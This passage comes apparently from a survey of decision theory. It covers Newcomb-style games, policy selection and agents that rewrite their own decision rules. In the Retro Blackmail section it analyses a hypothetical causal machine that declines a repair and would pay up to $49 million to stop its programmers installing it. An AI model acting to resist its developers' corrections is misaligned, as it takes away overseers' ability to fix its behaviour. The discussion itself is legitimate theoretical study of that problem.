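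Suppose the agent has reached the city. By the causal rule, she should not pay, because the rescue is over and paying would only make her $1,000 poorer. By the evidential rule, she should not pay either. In the desert, learning that she was going to pay would have been good news, because it would have meant that the driver would probably take her. In the city, she already knows that the driver took her, so the only news in paying is that she will be $1,000 poorer.

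She can work all this out in the desert, which means she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably notice. In dollars, the policy values are:

- pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- refuse on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Both theories lose by $979,010, and they would still lose if the driver were right only 51% of the time.

The example depends on the agent knowing how she will choose. A lie detector responds to what she believes, so someone who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would get the lift and keep her money. The example also assumes that she cares only about money and survival. Someone who would rather lose $1,000 than feel the shame of cheating her rescuer will pay whichever theory she follows.

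### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares take their second game from the writer Gary Drescher. It is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor, again 99% accurate, put the million in the second box if and only if it expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind *after seeing the second box full*. The player sees that the million is there.

Under both rules, taking both boxes now scores $1,001,000 and taking one scores $1,000,000. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace how the evidential theorist loses her reason for taking one box. In the ordinary game, her act is evidence of how she decides, and therefore of the prediction and the money. Seeing the prediction's result blocks that chain of evidence.

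A policy here has to cover two observations. If the second box is empty, she may as well take the $1,000, because the prediction was only about what she would do with a full one. That leaves two policies worth comparing:

- take one box if it is full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010
- take both if it is full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The difference is $979,010 again, because this is the hitchhiker's problem with $1,001,000 added to every outcome:

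| In the desert | Payoff | With the boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, keeps her money | $0 | Full box, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Rescued, pays | −$1,000 | Full box, takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Left behind | −$1,000,000 | Empty box, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from how the stories are told, since one emphasizes a pile of money and the other a death in the desert, with a hint of betrayal. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust, and they recommend taking one box. But a causal theorist could use the same equivalence to argue that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay, so it shows only that the two cases should be decided the same way. Their case for one box therefore rests on the policy values, since people who would take both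 boxes almost never see a full one.

The wording of the prediction matters. Suppose the predictor filled the second box whenever it expected her to take one box, without specifying what she would see. If she took one box only when the second was empty, every prediction about her would be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues report that the philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids this problem by banning such policies. No ban is needed if the prediction is about what she would do on seeing a full box.

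### A virus released only against payers

Soares and Fallenstein turn the same structure into a threat in a problem they call Counterfactual Blackmail. As in the scandal case, an AI researcher has a rich machine's source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the machine at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the machine can stop it only by wiring her $100 million. She doesn't want to lose her own money, so she will release the virus only if she is confident that the machine will pay.

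Once the virus is out and the message arrives, an agent following the causal rule pays, because paying $100 million will prevent a crash that would cost $150 million. Such an agent refused in the scandal case because paying would have prevented nothing. An agent following the evidential rule also pays, because, given that the virus is out, paying is better news by $50 million.

A machine with a policy of refusing to pay loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus. A machine that follows either theory pays and loses $100 million, and its willingness to pay makes it worth threatening.

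A less accurate researcher would sometimes release the virus against a machine that refuses. If she does so with probability *e*, refusing costs 150*e* million dollars on average. Assuming she always targets payers, refusing is the better policy when *e* is below two thirds.

The margin can be much smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to stop a program from publishing something that would cost the victim $1,000,000. If she wrongly targets 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, slightly less than paying. Above 0.1%, paying is the better policy. Policy values therefore don't support a general rule of never giving in to threats, because refusing is better only when refusers are sufficiently unlikely to be threatened.

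### Choosing the policy first

The remedy for all three games is *policy selection*, which means choosing the policy with the highest policy value and then following it whatever one observes. The machine compares "pay if the virus is released" with "refuse if the virus is released", using the beliefs it would have before the researcher made her prediction. Refusing has the higher policy value, so the machine refuses even after it finds that the virus has been released. For the same reason, the hitchhiker pays the driver and the player with the transparent boxes leaves the $1,000.

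Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among overall policies. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied it to an infinite decision problem in 2004. In 2009 Wei Dai made it one of the two components of updateless decision theory, and in 2010 Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's.

In most situations, policy selection changes nothing, because when nobody is predicting the player, the best policy is usually to do whatever looks best given each observation. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this makes policy selection the more flexible method. Someone who selects policies can still act on the latest evidence when that is the best policy, but someone who always acts on the latest evidence can't follow a different policy when that would be better. This is right, but it doesn't independently support the method, because policy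 selection picks whatever has the highest policy value and so never does worse by that measure.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that policy selection involves two changes, and that the first is useless without the second. The player has to evaluate whole policies instead of single acts, and she has to do so without taking her observation into account. Suppose she makes only the first change, and compares "one box if full" with "both if full" knowing that the box is full. The first policy gets her $1,000,000 and the second $1,001,000, so she still takes both. This is why MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness".

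The player also still needs a way to calculate the value of a policy, and the old disagreement about how to do this remains. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, neither player has an observation to set aside. A causal theorist who selects policies can treat her policy and her copy's as separate, with neither causing the other. MacDermott and colleagues show that she then still defects. But she takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because there her policy is a cause of the prediction.

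### Paying for a lost coin toss

Policy selection looks sensible in Parfit's hitchhiker because the person who pays has been rescued. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the person who pays gets no such benefit. Omega, a perfect predictor whom everyone trusts, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. Omega explains these rules to the player, tells her that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100.

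According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both standard theories refuse. Paying can't cause the coin to have landed heads, and once she knows that it landed tails, paying isn't evidence of a prize either. Policy selection pays, because of the values before the toss:

- pay after tails: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950
- refuse after tails: $0

The obvious objection is that this ignores what she knows. The coin has landed, she has lost, and paying $100 will get her nothing. In the desert, nearly everyone who has the payer's policy benefits from it, and everyone who actually hands over the $1,000 has been rescued. In the mugging, nobody who hands over the $100 gets the $10,000, because the prize goes only to people who are never asked to pay.

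(Things are different if Omega comes back regularly. The wiki reports an argument of Yudkowsky's that she should then pay to improve her chances in the next round. The causal rule seems to agree, since paying now might cause Omega to expect payment later.)

A defender of policy selection can reply with a symmetric version. Omega asks the player for $100 however the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would pay in both cases leaves with $9,900 for certain, and someone who would refuse in both leaves with nothing. It seems clear that one should be a payer here. But every payer in this version gets the prize, whereas the player who is asked to pay in the original gets nothing back. One can therefore accept the advice in the symmetric version and still think that the player in the original is throwing away $100.

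The post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, whose author would pay, raises the further question of where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. It describes the player's uncertainty before Omega told her the result, but she is no longer uncertain. She may not have heard of the game until after the toss, in which case she never had a chance to weigh both outcomes. Policy selection tells her to reason from a state of ignorance, and the answer can depend on which one. With these payoffs, paying is the better policy if the starting probability of heads is above about 1%, so someone who had known from the outset that tails was more than about 99% likely would refuse.

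The player also needs starting beliefs about which predictors she is likely to meet. A comment on *counterfactual mugging* introduces "No-mega", who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the player will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*, being a payer is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and being a refuser is worth 10,000*p* dollars. Refusing is better when *p* is above about a third.

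This doesn't make policy selection inconsistent, since every theory has to start with some beliefs. But evidence usually makes up for poor starting beliefs, and the policy selector can't rely on it in the same way. Even when Omega is standing in front of her, she has to give weight to the No-mega she might have met instead.

### Longer sequences of choices

A machine acts, observes the result and acts again, often with a plan for what to do later. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) worked out how each theory applies to such sequences. Their results suggest that planning ahead isn't enough to make an agent select policies.

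The agent has a hidden state, meaning facts about itself that it can't observe but that may influence both its acts and what happens to it. An evidential agent treats its acts as evidence about this state. When it predicts what it will observe next, it can condition either on just the act it is about to take or on its whole plan for the future. In the second case, it considers what sort of agent would follow such a plan.

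For the causal rule, the two versions are the same. An intervention cuts the arrows from the hidden state to the agent's acts, so the later acts in a plan say nothing about that state. Nor can they influence an observation that comes before them. Writing *h* for the history so far, *a* for the next act, *π* for a plan that begins with *a*, and *e* for the next observation, Everitt and colleagues prove that

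$$P(e \mid h, do(a)) = P(e \mid h, do(\pi))$$

The corresponding evidential probabilities, $P(e \mid h, a)$ and $P(e \mid h, \pi)$, can differ.

In one example, a parasite makes its hosts ill and also fond of cats. The agent has an even chance of being infected. It can see a doctor, who will cure any infection for a fee worth 4 units of utility. If it doesn't, it will certainly meet a kitten if healthy, and will meet one with probability 0.2 if infected. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit of utility and being ill subtracts 10. Infected agents pet a kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time, so both evidential versions plan not to pet it.

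They disagree about whether to see the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next act learns nothing about the parasite from skipping the appointment. It scores skipping at about −4.3, so it pays the fee. An agent that conditions on its whole plan also takes into account that it would leave a kitten alone, which is a sign of health. It scores skipping at about −3.5, so it stays at home. But its plan doesn't make it any healthier, much as refusing to smoke doesn't remove the lesion in the lesion problem.

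The figure of −3.5 depends on a technicality in the formal model, where an infected agent that meets no kitten still makes a second choice. This choice affects nothing, but it matches the plan only half the time, which makes infection look less likely. Without this choice, skipping the doctor would score about −5.1 and the agent would pay the fee after all. But the disagreement comes back if the agent can condition directly on its disposition to leave kittens alone, whether or not it meets one. Its probability of infection is then 0.2, and skipping the doctor scores −2.

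Conditioning on a whole plan differs from policy selection, as another of their examples shows. Before playing Newcomb's problem, the agent can look inside the closed box. It starts out thinking the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor is 99% accurate. A causal agent is indifferent to looking, since it takes both boxes either way and expects $501,000. An evidential agent that doesn't look takes one box and expects $990,000. If it looked, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so it expects only $501,000 from looking. It would therefore pay up to $489,000 to avoid a free look. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against the evidential rule, because information that a rational agent is free to ignore shouldn't make it expect to do worse.

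Conditioning on the whole plan doesn't remove the problem. The plan "look, then take one box anyway" also scores $990,000 on that version, but the agent wouldn't carry it out, because it would reconsider after seeing a full box and take both. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still follow at each step, so the agent has to avoid looking. A policy selector would carry out the plan, so it could look without losing any money.

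In a final variation, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. Both evidential versions decline, since they intend to take one box anyway. The causal agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction. Under the contract it will take one box, the predictor will foresee this, and the agent will end up with $700,000, more than the $501,000 it expects otherwise. If it selected policies, it could take one box without the contract and keep the $300,000.

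## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself would repair the fault

The causal agent that pays $300,000 for a contract is buying protection from its own later choices. A machine that could edit its own program wouldn't need the contract, because it could replace its decision rule before the rule cost it any money. Soares and Fallenstein raise this as an objection to their own project, asking why programmers should work out decision theory for a capable machine that has an incentive to improve the way it decides. They concede that a machine following either standard theory would remove much of the fault by itself. But some would remain, and a causal agent would resist having it removed.

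### Two chances to rewrite

Their first example is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. It has four steps:

1. The agent may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each of the two resulting agents may rewrite itself.
4. They play each other once.

Suppose the agent follows causal decision theory. Its copy will run whatever program the agent has at time 1, so a rewrite at time 1 causes both acts at time 4. The agent gets 2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, but only 1 if it leaves its program alone, because both then defect. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the rewrite.

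If the agent misses that chance, a rewrite at time 3 affects only the agent that makes it. The agent then faces the ordinary game against a copy, where the causal rule always scores defecting 1 higher than cooperating and so recommends no rewrite. Both agents leave their programs alone and get 1 each. Either would even give up almost a full unit of payoff to stop somebody else from making it cooperate.

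The agent wants the same thing at both times and has learned nothing unexpected in between. The only difference is that at time 1 its choice can still affect what the other agent does, but at time 3 it can't. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the best act depends on both the agent's goal and its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. The causal method gives different answers at different times.

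Rewriting oneself is a thorough form of precommitment. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a cruder one. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem arrives, a causal agent hires an assistant to shoot it if it doesn't leave the $1,000 behind. With a 99% accurate predictor, this arrangement is worth up to $979,000 to the agent. But if the agent later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it will pay up to $1,000 to do so, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty. An agent that has replaced its decision rule won't try to undo its commitment, because it no longer uses the rule that would lead it to do so.

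### What counts as stable

A decision theory is *stable under reflection* if an agent following it would not choose to replace it with another. In the abstract that MIRI published for his talk, Soares wrote that existing theories are not stable in this sense. Brian Skyrms had raised the question in 1982, when he observed that choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem. He called a rule *self-recommending* if an agent using it to make that choice would choose the same rule.

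Some reasons for wanting to replace a rule don't count against it. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes someone who knows that a coin landed heads and that she will have forgotten this by the time she bets. She would rather be a person who always bets on heads, but the problem is her memory, not her decision theory. Similarly, an alcoholic might do best to go to a bar and not drink, yet stay at home because he expects to give in. Meacham sets such cases aside by considering only agents whose values don't change, who revise their beliefs properly, and who are almost certain to follow their rule. He finds that neither standard theory always recommends itself even to these agents.

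Stability can't be the only test, though, because a useless decision theory can also be stable. Arbital's example is "alphabetical decision theory", which always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent using it would choose to keep it over switching to causal decision theory, because "alphabetical" comes before "causal".

### The rule that a causal agent would adopt

Soares and Fallenstein work out that if a causal agent gained the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m., it would become an agent that always does what would have looked best at 7 a.m. by the causal rule. This successor is nicknamed "Son of CDT".

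In Arbital's version, a predictor fills the boxes for Newcomb's problem at 9 a.m. If it scanned the agent at 8 a.m., after the rewrite, then the rewrite affected what the scan showed, so the successor takes one box. If it scanned the agent at 6 a.m., before the rewrite, the successor takes both boxes because the rewrite came too late to affect the scan. The predictor may be equally accurate in both cases, since it can foresee the rewrite from the 6 a.m. program. If it is 99% accurate, the successor averages $990,000 in the first case and $11,000 in the second.

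The agent writes in this exception instead of becoming a one-boxer because, at 7 a.m., it follows the causal rule and treats the 6 a.m. scan as fixed. By that rule, taking one box in a game based on the scan loses $1,000 and gains nothing, so a program with the exception scores higher than one without it.

The successor likewise cooperates with a copy of itself made after 7 a.m. and defects against one made at 6 a.m., even though the earlier copy also rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and ends up with an identical program.

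According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any machines that the successor builds will inherit the date. Even the decisions of a machine built years later would still depend on whether a predictor's information came from before or after that first rewrite. The successor is stable under reflection because, judged from 7 a.m., it has no reason to change again, though no one would have thought of designing a rule like this.

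The agent's beliefs at the time of the rewrite matter too. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 after a lost coin toss. If the agent rewrote itself at 7 a.m. without knowing the result, its successor should pay, provided that Omega's prediction used information from after 7 a.m. But if Omega had approached the agent before the rewrite, the agent already knew that it had lost, and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that the rewrite then gives it no reason to pay.

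### Blackmail with the original code

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem exploits the successor's indifference to earlier information. It repeats their game with the market-crashing virus, in which the machine can pay $100 million or lose $150 million, and the honest researcher releases the virus only if she expects the machine to pay. This time she has the machine's original source code, and the machine gets a chance to rewrite itself after she obtains the code but before she decides. She knows this and takes it into account.

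The useful repair would make the machine refuse to pay. If the machine would make this repair, the researcher can tell from its original code, so she doesn't release the virus and the machine loses nothing.

To make her prediction, she works out what an instance of the original program would do when offered the repair. The causal rule treats that instance's decision as separate from the real machine's:

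| | Instance accepts the repair | Instance declines it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine accepts the repair | No virus, loses nothing | Virus released, refuses to pay, loses $150 million |
| Machine declines it | No virus, loses nothing | Virus released, pays, loses $100 million |

Let *r* be the machine's probability that the instance accepts. In millions of dollars, the causal scores are:

- accept the repair: −150(1 − *r*)
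- decline the repair: −100(1 − *r*)

Declining scores higher by 50(1 − *r*), so the machine declines unless it is certain that the instance accepts. The instance runs the same program, so it also declines. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the machine pays $100 million. If the prediction is accurate, only the top left and bottom right outcomes can happen, and the machine has chosen the worse of the two.

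The machine might even pay to avoid the repair. Suppose its programmers are about to install the repair, and the machine is certain that the instance has declined (*r* = 0). It expects to lose $150 million with the repair and $100 million without it, so any fee below $50 million looks worthwhile. Soares and Fallenstein's figure of $49 million comes from this calculation. A machine that paid this much and then gave in to the blackmail would lose $149 million, which is $1 million less than it expected to lose with the repair. The most the machine would pay falls as it becomes less sure that the instance has declined, reaching $25 million at *r* = 0.5.

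A causal machine would decline the repair even if it were offered before the researcher obtained the code, because the original program was fixed from the moment the machine existed. Policy selection wouldn't change this if the machine still evaluates policies by their causal effects, since its policy has no effect on what the researcher reads.

Soares and Fallenstein want a theory under which the machine could instead reason that the instance will reach the same conclusion it does, because both have the same program and face the same choice. If the machine accepts the repair, the instance will too, and there will be no blackmail.

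### What the example assumes

The researcher's honesty matters because the machine has to believe that paying will stop the virus. If it expected her to take the money and crash the market anyway, it would refuse to pay with or without the repair.

She must also base her prediction only on the original code. If she read the machine's current program before deciding, accepting the repair would *cause* her to hold back, and the causal rule would recommend the repair. A causal machine would therefore try to show her its new code. But she has a reason not to look, because a causal machine then has no reason to repair itself, and she collects $100 million.

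The causal graph is a more doubtful assumption. It gives the machine and the instance separate places, which assumes that the machine can tell which of them it is. If the researcher predicts by running a detailed simulation, the machine may not be able to tell. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes how this kind of uncertainty can lead even a causal agent to act as policy selection recommends.

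Suppose the machine gives probability *s* to being the simulated instance, and that in either case it cares about the real machine's money. Suppose also that it expects the other one to decline. If it is the instance, accepting the repair prevents the virus and saves $100 million. If it is the real machine, accepting costs $50 million. The advantage of accepting, in millions, is

$$100s - 50(1-s) = 150s - 50$$

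which is positive when *s* is above one third. At even odds, the causal rule favours the repair by $25 million. (If the other one might accept, the case for accepting is stronger still.)

This escape is unreliable. The researcher could simulate a version of the machine with different goals, which would have no reason to protect the real machine's money. She could also use a simulation too coarse for the machine to mistake for itself, or prove something about the code without running it. Retro Blackmail therefore shows a fault in causal agents that know whether they are real or simulated, and a clever blackmailer would try to make sure they know this.

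### Whether evidential decision theory has the same trouble

Soares and Fallenstein say that evidential decision theory is also unstable, "for similar reasons", but they give no example. Before the letter about the scandal arrives, an evidential machine prefers a policy of refusing to pay, so it would rewrite itself to refuse. Meacham uses Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Before she looks, an evidential player would prefer to follow a rule of taking one box whatever she sees.

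The causal and evidential agents' advice changes for different reasons. The causal agent's advice changes between time 1 and time 3 because its choice can no longer causally affect what the copy does. An evidential agent's advice stays the same over that period. At time 3 its own cooperation is still evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates without rewriting itself. Its advice changes when it learns something, such as that the letter has come or that the box is full.

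An evidential machine would also accept the repair in Retro Blackmail, because accepting is evidence that the instance accepts too and that there will be no virus, while declining is evidence of a $100 million loss. It would decline if it could make the repair only after learning that the virus was out.

Suppose that in the counterfactual mugging, Omega bases its prediction on what an agent was like before the rewrite, but tosses the coin afterwards. A causal agent's successor refuses to pay, because the rewrite can't have caused the prediction. An evidential agent's successor can still pay, because the rewrite was evidence about the prediction. Meacham finds the same difference in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor decides before the player is born. A causal player who can bind herself to any plan still takes both boxes and gets $1,000, whereas an evidential player takes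 one.

The evidential successor also has a limit, because a player who begins life knowing what is in both boxes takes both, even if she can bind herself. Meacham doesn't count this against the theory, because the player never expected one-boxers to end up richer.

The two theories do share a reason for instability in a case without a predictor. In Satan's Apple, which Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so under either theory she accepts each piece and ends up with −9. Both theories would also have her bind herself in advance to stop after the first hundred. This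 supports the claim that the two theories are unstable for similar reasons, although no machine could play this game.

### How much an early rewrite saves

A defender of causal decision theory can reply that the remaining losses are small. A causal machine can adopt the successor rule at the first opportunity, without knowing which games it will meet, and from then on it does well whenever a predictor relies on information from after the rewrite. It takes one box, pays the driver in the desert, refuses ordinary blackmail and cooperates with later copies. If, say, one Newcomb game in a hundred relied on information from before the rewrite, the machine's average loss would fall from $979,000 to $9,790 a game.

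The reply is right about most of the loss. Soares and Fallenstein answer that the proportion isn't fixed, because anyone who has the original code can choose to base a prediction on it. How much this matters depends on who has the code and how useful it is for predicting a machine that has since learned a great deal. Developers could guard or delete the code, but a machine has to understand the problem before it can rewrite itself to fix it, and by then many earlier versions of the machine may be stored.

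An agent that has rewritten itself can still lose when no thief or blackmailer is involved. If a company starts two instances of a causal machine at 6 a.m., each maximizing only its own payoff, and both rewrite themselves at 7 a.m., they will still defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma at noon. Each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated, and neither detects a fault in its new program.

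## Whether losing shows that a theory is wrong

In each of the eleven games below, at least one of the two theories loses, meaning that another policy available to the same player has a higher value. The amounts assume the stakes and predictor accuracies given in earlier sections.

| Game | Causal theory's choice | Loses | Evidential theory's choice | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | $979,000 | Takes one | – |
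| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defects | 1 unit | Cooperates | – |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | – | Abstains, unless the tickle defence works | $1,000 |
| Letter about the scandal | Refuses to pay | – | Pays | $99.6 million |
| Damascus, with a coin for sale | Turns down the coin | 3.9 units | Buys the coin | – |
| Two boxes at a dollar each | Buys a box | 25 cents | Buys neither | – |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuses to pay | $979,010 | Refuses to pay | $979,010 |
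| Newcomb's problem, transparent boxes | Takes both boxes | $979,010 | Takes both boxes | $979,010 |
| Market virus | Pays | $100 million | Pays | $100 million |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses to pay | $4,950 | Refuses to pay | $4,950 |
| Market virus, original code | Declines the repair, then pays | $100 million | Accepts the repair | – |

Causal decision theory loses nine of these games and evidential decision theory loses six. These counts are weak evidence against either theory, because philosophers designed most of the games to make one theory or the other lose.

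### What the games have in common

In the nine games that causal decision theory loses, information about how the agent decides reaches her payoff by a route that doesn't run through her act. The graphs of MacDermott and colleagues make this exact. In their *mechanised* causal graphs, every ordinary variable has a second variable attached, its mechanism, which fixes how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's *decision rule*, and in a game with a single choice the rule is the same thing as her policy. In Newcomb's problem, two routes lead from the rule to the payoff:

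- rule → act → payoff
- rule → how the predictor predicts → prediction → payoff

Write *D* for the act, *R* for the rule, *O* for whatever the agent has observed and *U* for her utility. The evidential score, the causal score and the policy value are then

$$E[U \mid D=d,\, O=o] \qquad E[U \mid do(D=d),\, O=o] \qquad E[U \mid do(R=r)]$$

Changing an agent's decision rule changes its payoff in two ways, through the act it chooses and through the prediction. Causal decision theory leaves out the second when it scores an act, and evidential decision theory includes it only if the agent hasn't already seen what the predictor did. Causal decision theory loses when the effect through the prediction is worth more than the act can gain.

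The graph also shows why the predictor has to respond to the rule. With transparent boxes, the player looks before she chooses, so the prediction influences her act. If her act also influenced the prediction, the arrows would form a loop.

The copy game fits this pattern only if changing a player's rule means changing what the shared source code computes wherever it runs. If it means changing only what her own machine runs, the change doesn't affect what the copy does. Counting defecting as a loss, as the table does, assumes the first meaning.

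In the two games that only evidential decision theory loses, the agent's rule has no influence on whether there is a lesion or a scandal. Evidential theorists lose these games because they respond to a correlation that they can't exploit by changing their rule, while causal theorists lose other games by ignoring an influence that their rule does have.

### The argument from riches

Weatherson sets out the "why ain'cha rich?" argument in steps that he adapts from Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*:

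1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore causal decision theory recommends the foreseeably worse option.

One-boxers conclude that taking one box is rational and that causal decision theory is wrong. Hardly anybody disputes the averages, but they compare two groups of people, whereas the fourth step compares two options open to one person. A two-boxer accepts the comparison between groups but says that the person standing in front of the boxes does better by taking both.

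Lewis's version of this reply, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, is that when two-boxers chose, "there were no millions to be had", because the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. Lewis says the predictor "pre-rewarded" those people, since their choice didn't cause the money to be there.

Greene thinks it is misleading to say that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor pays anyone he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, even someone who just dislikes transparent boxes. Greene thinks a causal theorist should simply accept that rational people sometimes end up poorer.

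Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers must accept that too. If a predictor could do the same thing to any account of rationality, the taunt would be no threat to causal theorists in particular. So he imagined that the predictor changes sides and leaves the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by the *evidential* rule. Let $m_1$ be the player's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and $m_2$ her probability that it is there if she takes both. The evidential rule favours one box when $m_1$ is greater than $m_2 + 0.001$. There are three possibilities:

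- Taking one box is irrational. Then one-boxers get the million, so $m_1$ is near 1 and $m_2$ near 0, which makes taking one box rational.
- Taking both is irrational. Then $m_1$ is near 0 and $m_2$ near 1, which makes taking both rational.
- The acts tie. Then neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and the acts don't tie.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so there can't be such a game. Anyone who expects the predictor to have rewarded a choice already has an evidential reason to make it. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the dispute is a standoff, because one-boxers and two-boxers can each consistently keep their view of whether the one-boxers' riches prove anything. In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Adam Bales also finds a deadlock, and he argues that a newer form of the argument, by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, doesn't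 break it.

Lewis's proof assumes that the player is unsure whether the million is there. When the boxes are transparent, she can see whether it is, and evidential theorists do as badly as causal theorists. Greene therefore thinks that evidential theorists' success in the original game doesn't vindicate them. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, takes the same case as evidence against the whole argument that losing shows a theory is wrong. He says that people who leave the $1,000 behind after seeing what is in both boxes are insane, and that everybody can foresee that they will end up the richest. This is persuasive only to a reader who already agrees that they are insane, and a policy selector would say that they are the only players who chose well.

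### Which comparison is fair

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents an argument between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, about a game show on which both played Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $10,000 and the predictor is right 90% of the time, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $110,000.

Chloe complains that Erica had more money in front of her. Erica can't simply dismiss this, because she has used the same excuse. In an earlier round with two transparent cups, a contestant named Fred saw $100 in one and $10 in the other, and took only the $100. When Erica played, the first cup was empty and she left with $10. She doesn't think Fred chose better, because he could see $100 and she couldn't. Erica's standard is that two people's winnings are comparable if they had the same options, wanted the same things and had the same evidence, so she can compare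 herself with Chloe but not with Fred.

Chloe thinks fairness also requires that both players have the same opportunities. If they face the same run of full and empty boxes, the two-boxer comes out $10,000 ahead.

Chloe's test breaks down when the show offers a choice between a black door and a white door. The predictor, now 80% accurate, puts $100 behind the door it predicts the contestant won't open. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door with the money in the same places. The reverse holds for someone who always opens the white door, so both choices fail the test. This happens because the test holds the predictions fixed, and so compares a player the predictor usually gets right with one it would usually get wrong.

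Chloe finally gives up on putting both players in the same long run. She asks instead how much each choice *adds*, compared with the alternative, in the long run that a person making that choice should expect:

$$\text{added}(A) = \sum_K P(K \mid A)\,[\,U(K \text{ and } A) - U(K \text{ and not } A)\,]$$

Taking both boxes adds $10,000, and taking one box subtracts $10,000. Opening either door subtracts $60, so she may open whichever she likes. Chloe now has a link between rationality and the wealth that a choice creates, but a person can create more wealth than her neighbour and still end up poorer.

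In another round, the predictor is 90% accurate. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take Y, and nothing otherwise. Always taking X averages $10, and always taking Y averages $20. But someone who takes Y leaves an average of $90 in X, so she gives up $70 on average. Someone who takes X leaves $20 in Y, so she gives up only $10 on average. Chloe's test therefore favours X, although it pays half as much.

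Erica calls this silly, and it is hard to disagree, because no one who is predictable can collect the $90 that Chloe accuses her of wasting. Anyone who rejects Chloe's verdict on the envelopes for that reason should also have doubts about two-boxing, since no one who is predictable can regularly collect both the million and the $10,000.

### Games in which evidential theorists end up poorer

Arntzenius also describes a case where causal theorists end up richer. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their baseball games, and before each game Mary must place one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she chooses, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win her bet.

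| | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| Told "you will win" | +$1 | +$2 |
| Told "you will lose" | −$2 | −$1 |
| Average if she always bets this way | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

If Mary follows the evidential rule, she bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because that bet is better by $1 in both rows. She loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal theorist keeps betting on the Yankees because they are likely to win and her bet can't affect that.

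This relies on an assumption that Arntzenius makes in a footnote, that the causal theorist has no beliefs about which bet she will place. If she expects to back the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she should infer that the Red Sox will win, and switch. But once she expects to back the Red Sox, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win, so she should switch back. Her problem is then much like that of the man in Damascus.

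In the first of two objections, Ahmed and Price argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's account of when someone can coherently believe that she affects the past. There are certainly policies that the example can't accommodate. If Mary plans to back the Yankees when told that she will win and the Red Sox when told that she will lose, then neither announcement can be true on a day when the Red Sox win.

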